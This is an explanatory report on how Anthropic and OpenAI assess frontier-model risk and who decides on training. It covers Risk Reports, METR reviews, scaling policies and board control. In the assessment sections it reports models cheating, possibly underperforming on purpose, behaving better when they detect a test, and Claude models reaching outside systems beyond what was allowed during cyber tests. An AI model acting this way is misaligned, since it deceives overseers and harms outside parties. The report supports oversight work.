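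Anthropic's first regular Risk Report, later that month, relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low if it had only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of newer evidence, including its own tests, that did not exist when Anthropic began training Opus 4.6 or even when it released the model.

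### Assessing alignment

An alignment assessment examines what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Assessors put the model in invented situations where it could deceive, cheat or sabotage its work. They also search records of its training and internal use for similar behavior, and read the reasoning it writes before answering. Some also study the activity inside the network. To check their methods, assessors can deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the methods detect it.

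METR combined several of these methods when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Deliberate underperformance would have invalidated the capability tests. METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. The answers raised METR's confidence, though this part depended on what OpenAI chose to tell it.

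A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that this might be more common than it believed. Training can also produce good scores without good behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

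The opposite error, in which a model mistakes a real situation for a test, has already caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

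Anthropic found three of the cases in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found a fourth among transcripts the search had missed. This case dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Evidence of it therefore existed before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, but nobody noticed it for about seven months. The company then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

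The number of test runs also limits what an assessment can show. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times. In nine of the runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had roughly a one in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the behaviour had occurred once in a thousand runs, there would have been about a 96% chance that none of the 43 runs showed it. A model in wide use inside a company may carry out many thousands of tasks a day, so an event that rare would still happen often.

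### When Risk Reports appear

Anthropic brings much of this evidence together in its Risk Reports. Under the policy in force since July 2026, it publishes one every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model and any internal model the company has judged to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. It must include any model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

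Anthropic must produce an analysis between Risk Reports when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or when it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish from the date of the determination, which may be well after staff began using the model. Starting a training run does not require a Risk Report or an update.

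Reporting on a fixed schedule covers models that Anthropic never releases, and it avoids tying reports to the start of training, which is hard to place at a single point. The reports also explain why Anthropic thinks it should continue developing models, so they can inform the next run. But a three-month run could begin and end between two reports. If Anthropic deploys a model internally during such a gap, the policy requires a review afterward, in which the next report discusses whether the deployment still looks reasonable.

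The August 2026 report was published on August 14, with a coverage date of July 15. Staff were already heavily using Model 2, the most capable model it covered. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE. The UK institute had reported its findings about Mythos 5 ten days before publication, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts and did not publish its analysis until October 23.

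Some disclosures concerned training itself. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, lists a case in which Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Nobody could have reported such a mistake before the run, but a review at a checkpoint might have caught it.

### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

METR published its first review of the August report on October 20, 97 days after the coverage date. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out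 misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough to do great harm, people planning each more capable model have less reason to expect its risk to be low.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but did neither. It has since widened METR's access. According to a Japanese news article by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk assessors, and that it would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis.

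Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's second investigation, of research acceleration, which went much deeper. The team spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, between mid-August and late October, and put in roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that person's work. But METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

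METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

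The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, but the size of the acceleration is much less certain, and outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only the general kinds of material, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

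The estimate matters because Anthropic's policy also uses a doubling as its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

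In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the twofold threshold, which it described as an early warning. Anyone deciding on a new run who had read the private report therefore knew that the threshold was closer than the public statement suggested.

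Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, but she judged from the public version that Anthropic had already met the threshold. She notes that earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic came closest to replying to METR in its amended share-sale filing of November 10, where it said that it had now met the threshold, judging by the future models it expected.

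### Forecasts, and how long they last

The November 10 statement is unusual because it is a public risk forecast with consequences under a company's policy. For example, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold. But the statement did not name a model or a training run. There is no known published forecast of a named model's risks that was made before its training began, although one may exist.

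A partial substitute is a safety argument that extends to future models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models deployed that summer posed a very low but not negligible risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company argued this also held for future models within a stated scope. Before launch, however, nobody can be sure that a new model will fall within that scope. The private material METR saw at Anthropic also included "forecasts of a future model's metrics", according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). It is not public whether these forecasts covered risks as well as performance.

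Any such forecast now goes out of date sooner. Suppose an assessment remains useful until models have improved as much as they once did in six months. If progress doubles in speed, the assessment lasts three months, and a report published every six months would have to cover what used to be a year's progress. At the ends of METR's range, the assessment lasts about four and a half months or two months.

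Progress can also come in jumps. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's index, puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 points and Mythos Preview, which appeared two months later, at about 161. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic published its February Risk Report only six weeks before Mythos Preview appeared.

A forecast made at launch has to hold through pretraining, reinforcement learning and testing. The compute it depends on is easy to predict, since a company buys it long in advance. But METR found that growth in compute did not explain the acceleration, which suggests that much of it came from better methods. Researchers may invent some of these methods after the run has started, and scaling laws fitted to the old methods will not include their effect. The practical remedy is to test checkpoints more often and decide again whether to continue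 the run.

Professional forecasters of AI progress were surprised too. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in his forecasting group, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. Less than three months later, after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every member of the group now expected this in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development substantially.

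## Who decides at Anthropic?

At Anthropic, two people jointly decide whether a model's risks are acceptable: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally hear of the decision afterwards. These rules come from version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2.

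Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company can rewrite it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### The procedure in version 3.4

The procedure centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic's own specialists draft after assessing the risks. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the staff's criticisms to the board and the LTBT.

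The procedure covers training as well as release, because development includes training. But Anthropic does not have to issue a Risk Report before it starts a training run. The closest thing to a rule on who may start one is the RSO's duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions". The policy does not define "relevant", though it makes the RSO responsible for interpreting unclear passages.

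The board and the LTBT have more power in one situation, when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. In that situation, both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report, so each has a veto.

For example, suppose Anthropic found that a new model could help a small group make a biological weapon, and that a rival's model could already do the same. If Anthropic argued for proceeding because its own model would add little risk, it would need approval from both the board and the LTBT. If it argued instead that its safeguards kept the risk low whatever rivals did, the chief executive and the RSO could decide alone. The policy doesn't name anyone to judge when marginal risk plays a "major role". The RSO presumably makes that judgment too, so one of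 the two people whose power the rule limits would decide when it applies.

The LTBT gained some smaller rights in April 2026. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly on model training, tests and safeguards. They can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. But reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the LTBT do and have 30 days to comment, so they could deliver their findings about five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report.

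Staff are another check. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. The board receives a quarterly summary of these reports. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.

### The pause rule in version 2.2

Version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, gave the final decision to the same two people but limited what they could decide. Its basic promise was that Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

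The rule on pausing applied when a model needed the stronger security measures known as ASL-3 and Anthropic could not put them in place at once. The company first had to find temporary measures that protected the model's weights as well as ASL-3 would. If it couldn't, it had to delete the weights. In the meantime, it could not train another model of equal or greater ability. Engineers would monitor any model in pretraining, and if one matched the restricted model's ability, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and shown that it was sufficient.

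The company measured "caught up" in effective compute. If the restricted model had an effective compute of 1, and a new run would reach 1 on day 40 and finish at 2 on day 80, training would have to stop on day 40. It could resume once the security was ready, even if the safeguards against misuse by customers were not. The pause protected against theft but did not address every danger of training. It gave engineers a measurable point at which to stop, and Anthropic promised to prepare for such pauses and rehearse them.

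Version 2.2 also gave the board and the LTBT earlier notice. If the chief executive and the RSO decided to proceed with training above a capability threshold, they had to share their decision and the evidence with both before the company moved forward. Neither body had a right to approve the decision, but directors could object before the company acted on it.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
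|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO |
| When training must stop | When a run catches up with a model whose required security is not in place | No general rule; Anthropic promises delays in two scenarios that depend on its competitors |
| When the board and LTBT hear of a decision | Before the company moves forward | Promptly after approval |
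| If less careful rivals are the reason for going ahead | The board can lower the required safeguards after consulting the LTBT | The board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report |

### Why Anthropic dropped the rule

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, replaced this system. Anthropic now lists the safety measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and separately recommends a more demanding set for the whole industry. It no longer promises to meet the more demanding set on its own, or to stop training until it does.

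Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on all the companies building frontier models. If one careful company paused and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

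The argument depends on two claims. The first is that rivals would carry on if Anthropic paused, which is plausible when several companies are close together. The second, that Anthropic reduces risk by staying at the frontier, is harder to establish, because its presence also pushes rivals to move faster and its own models add some danger. Anthropic has an obvious financial interest in believing the second claim. The claim could still be true, but that interest is a good reason for someone else to check it.

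Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defended the change in a personal capacity. He expected some people to be upset that the company was giving up hard commitments. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The text of version 2.2 supports him. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate them.

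But the footnote also weakens the company's case. Version 2.2 already provided for a reckless rival, so the argument from competition doesn't explain why Anthropic had to change the rule for every other case. Under the old policy, it would pause unless it could point to such a rival, whereas under the new one it continues unless it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Companies seldom know much about each other's unreleased models and defences. When Anthropic lacks good evidence, it can now keep training where the old rule would have led to a pause. Critics who relied on the earlier promise therefore have a reasonable complaint, even though Anthropic never called the promise permanent.

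The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, partly supported the new policy. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. GovAI also welcomed the Risk Reports and the published safety goals, but noted that both still depend largely on Anthropic's account of itself. It worried mainly that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. It left open whether the update would do more good than harm.

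GovAI's point about honesty is strongest if Anthropic would not have paused when the time came. Outsiders can't know that, but if Anthropic had retained the rule, it would have had to stop or break the rule publicly. Version 3.4 removes that pressure in most cases. In exchange, it gives the LTBT's trustees a veto over arguments from marginal risk, which Anthropic considers the case most likely to matter. Previously, the board only had to consult them.

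After the February rewrite, some readers wondered whether Anthropic could still choose to pause. In April, the company clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit. The current text adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no commitment applies.

### The delays Anthropic still promises

Appendix A of version 3.4 contains the remaining commitments to delay. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if the pace of progress doubles or if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost.

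Anthropic promises to delay if it has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It may then continue development or deployment only once it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection. If just one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

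These commitments do not cover a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not. Suppose three rivals are about to build highly capable models, and two can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither commitment applies. The same is true if the third company discloses too little for anyone to tell whether it is careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in.

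### The research-automation threshold

On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is going.

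The difference matters because some of the policy's rules apply to the company's progress and others to a particular model. For example, the policy requires outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports only once a model has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic maintains that no existing model has, it could argue that this rule doesn't yet apply. But the policy also lists a review by a disinterested outside expert among the company's own plans for this threshold, so going without one would be hard to justify.

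Several other plans also apply at the threshold. Anthropic says it will complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, and systematically assess its models' alignment. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal for its safeguards against biological weapons on October 6, almost three months early. It had launched the security projects by April.

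The policy's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. At this threshold, a developer should be able to show that even the best-resourced states could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe, unless those states are part of a credible safety regime. It should also be able to show that no malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it meets this standard, but has not promised to meet it before training the next model. The next report is due by February 14, 2027.

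The declaration also does not seem to trigger the delays in Appendix A. Anthropic might well be about to build a highly capable model, since it based the declaration on future models. But the first promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models struggled against OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026, which would make it hard for Anthropic to show a clear lead. The second promise requires strong evidence that all the relevant rivals are careful, and Anthropic has not announced any such finding.

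Version 2.2 was stricter about comparable findings. Its highest research threshold covered an observed or projected doubling in the pace of progress, and a model that reached it needed at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic's basic commitment was not to train or deploy such a model without that protection, unless it used the exception for reckless rivals. The two thresholds use different baselines, so the November finding might not have met the older one.

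On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It went beyond what version 3.4 appears to require. Pausing release doesn't by itself prevent Anthropic from training more capable models.

### Who controls the company

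The chief executive answers to the board, so the power to elect directors matters when a safety dispute goes beyond the two people named in the policy. Anthropic divides that power between its founders and the trustees of the LTBT. A special class of stock gives the LTBT power over a majority of the seats, according to Anthropic's October share-sale filing. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of those seats needs additional approval.

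The seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that the founders own only about a tenth of Anthropic's shares, most of which they have pledged to give away. Giving those shares away would not change their votes from the Class F share.

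If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary Class A shares. It disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trustees' share doesn't expire, so their relative power should grow as the founders leave.

The founders also currently hold influential positions inside the company. Dario Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs it. The trustees can outvote the founders only through the directors the trust elects, who are free to vote as they choose.

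The LTBT has five seats, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed in October. According to Lichtenberg, the four trustees are the following:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

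The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are experienced, but none made a career in AI research. Mowshowitz calls the LTBT a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees will therefore depend heavily on Anthropic's briefings, or on outside reviewers, to judge whether a training run is dangerous.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the LTBT's trustees. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. If this reading is right, the founders cannot overrule the trustees without the employees' votes.

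Sharma explains that the trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each go to court on their own to enforce the agreement that sets up the trust. Other shareholders must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that much throughout the case, so nobody who first bought Anthropic's shares on the market could qualify before November 19, 2027. In practice, enforcement will probably depend on the people who already run or oversee Anthropic. The 10% rule covers lawsuits to enforce the trust agreement, not every kind of shareholder lawsuit.

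The board also has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of Anthropic's models. According to Sharma, the filing describes oversight and a review before each release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Neither requires the committee to approve a training run.

### When the RSO objects to a run

Suppose Amodei wants to launch a large training run, but the RSO believes the company's monitoring won't be ready for the resulting model. Under the most natural reading of version 3.4, the run can't go ahead. Relevant development decisions need the RSO's approval, and the RSO could reasonably rule that a run of this size is relevant. Amodei and the RSO must also make the final determination on a Risk Report together.

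But the policy contains no procedure for a disagreement, so it's unclear whether the run would wait, the board would decide, or the chief executive's view would prevail. The board could presumably settle it, because it has authority over management and can change the policy. Sharma, writing from an investor's point of view, also asks how Anthropic would resolve disagreements and whether its safeguards would survive the financial pressure of a delay.

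Sharma suggests that companies plan for a 90-day delay. Anthropic's payment commitments, at about $194 million a day, would come to about $17.5 billion over that time. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, so the company could afford to wait, especially since it would keep earning money from its existing models. Amodei's stronger argument would be that a rival might pull ahead during those three months.

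If the RSO still refused, Amodei might try to appoint someone else. The policy requires Anthropic to have an RSO but has no rule on who appoints or dismisses that person. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder with a say over the Class F share would be harder to remove than an ordinary employee, but the policy does not reserve the post for a founder. If the chief executive can replace the RSO at will, the RSO's power to refuse is not a full veto.

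Amodei could also go ahead without approval. The RSO or any other employee could then report a breach, and the policy forbids retaliation for doing so. The company would have to investigate promptly and, if it confirmed the breach and found a material safety risk, tell the board. But an engineer can start a run in minutes and an investigation might take weeks, so training could begin before the investigation ended.

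The LTBT has no direct power to stop the run unless marginal risk plays a major role in the case for it. The trustees could ask for an outside review, but only of a Risk Report. To force a halt, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, and those directors or their successors would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. The threat of dismissal is serious, but this process would be a slow way to settle a dispute about one training run.

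The directors and trustees might not know about the dispute. The chief executive and the RSO must inform them after approving a Risk Report, but a refusal to approve doesn't trigger this requirement. The trustees' regular briefings cover model training and might reveal the dispute, depending on when the next one is. Otherwise, an RSO who wanted the board to intervene before the launch would have to go to the directors personally.

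## Who decides at OpenAI?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on severe risks from the company's models. A staff group, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), advises on the decision, and directors can review and reverse it. These rules mostly govern release, and apply to training only when a model is extremely dangerous or seems likely to become so. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed much stricter rules for part of training, but had not made them binding.

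### Advice, decision and review

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is now in its second version. It covers three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research (AI self-improvement). It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

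Before a release that the framework covers, staff run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the SAG, a group of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders, before it decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, which protections would prevent it and how well they work. The SAG can then recommend release, request more evidence, or propose stronger protections or a more limited release.

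The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can decide without the SAG, which under the appendix has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who settles any disagreement among them.

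The SAG's right to advise is fairly weak, because the person who receives the advice chooses the advisers. The SAG does, however, make the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power on paper, since relevant decisions there need that officer's approval. OpenAI's arrangement does make it clear who is accountable, and an advisory group that could stall a decision might also delay an urgent safety fix.

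The SAG depends on the staff who test the models, and whether their team still exists is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a group of directors that OpenAI set up in May 2024, sits above management. Four months later, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become independent of management and that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The committee's remit included safety measures in development and deployment. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SSC can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, but the power to reverse a decision or order a different course belongs to the full board.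 The framework sets no deadline for telling the SSC about a decision, whereas Anthropic has to inform its board promptly after approving a Risk Report.

### When the framework applies to training

The Preparedness Framework covers new or updated deployments. These include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any AI agent, even one used only internally, that substantially extends what models can do. Launching a pretraining run is not on the list. OpenAI must choose a checkpoint to test during development only if its forecasts and threat analyses suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release.

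The thresholds also have consequences for training. Each kind of ability has two of them, High and Critical.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the most serious US category; or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat with no human involvement |
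| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant software flaws | With tools, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them unaided; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal |
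| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist; or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |

A High model needs tighter security during development and, for biological and cyber threats, safeguards against misuse before release. If it is High in cybersecurity, it also needs protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. None of this requires OpenAI to stop training.

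At the Critical level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough. Training can then resume, but only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI writes the standard and judges whether it has met it.

The Safety Advisory Group declares that a model has crossed a threshold, based on the Capabilities Report and its own judgment of the other evidence. Neither an outside body nor the board's Safety and Security Committee has to confirm the finding. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, so it could presumably reject the finding or the halt that should follow. It would then be up to the board to reverse that decision.

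The second Critical test for self-improvement would be met late, because it requires OpenAI to produce new model generations in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months. OpenAI's example of a new generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have produced three generations by the time the model met the test, or about 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 rate. The first test, a superhuman research scientist, is supposed to give an earlier warning, but the framework doesn't define how to recognise one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only a doubling of the pace. The two companies use different baselines, but OpenAI could be well past a doubling without reaching Critical.

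The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so in principle this rule could apply before a run begins. But the framework does not specify who makes the forecast or how likely the outcome must be, and nobody can yet forecast dangerous abilities reliably.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it didn't do so in time. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach that level and described the safeguards such a model requires. By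 then OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). No published replacement for the 2025 version is known.

OpenAI can tighten its rules for training without a new framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new monitoring system that checks every token a model reads or produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system adds about 20% to the compute bill. In August, OpenAI made it mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at or above a level of ability it calls Sol. This requirement is a real constraint on training, but management could presumably relax it as easily as they introduced it.

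OpenAI can also lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent of the vetoes that Anthropic's board and trust hold over such arguments, so the chief executive decides through the ordinary process.

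### The 2025 restructuring

When OpenAI wrote Appendix B, "the Board" meant the board of a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. That board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that left it with two main boards.

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a profit-making company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. Regardless of the size of its stake, the Foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove all its directors, whereas Anthropic's trust can elect only a majority of Anthropic's directors.

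The plan could go ahead only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, did not oppose it. Both supervise charities and had to consider whether the nonprofit was giving up too much. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. In return, OpenAI accepted several terms on safety.

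On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. This rule protects a director who votes for a costly delay, but it does less to restrain one who believes the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of its rivals.

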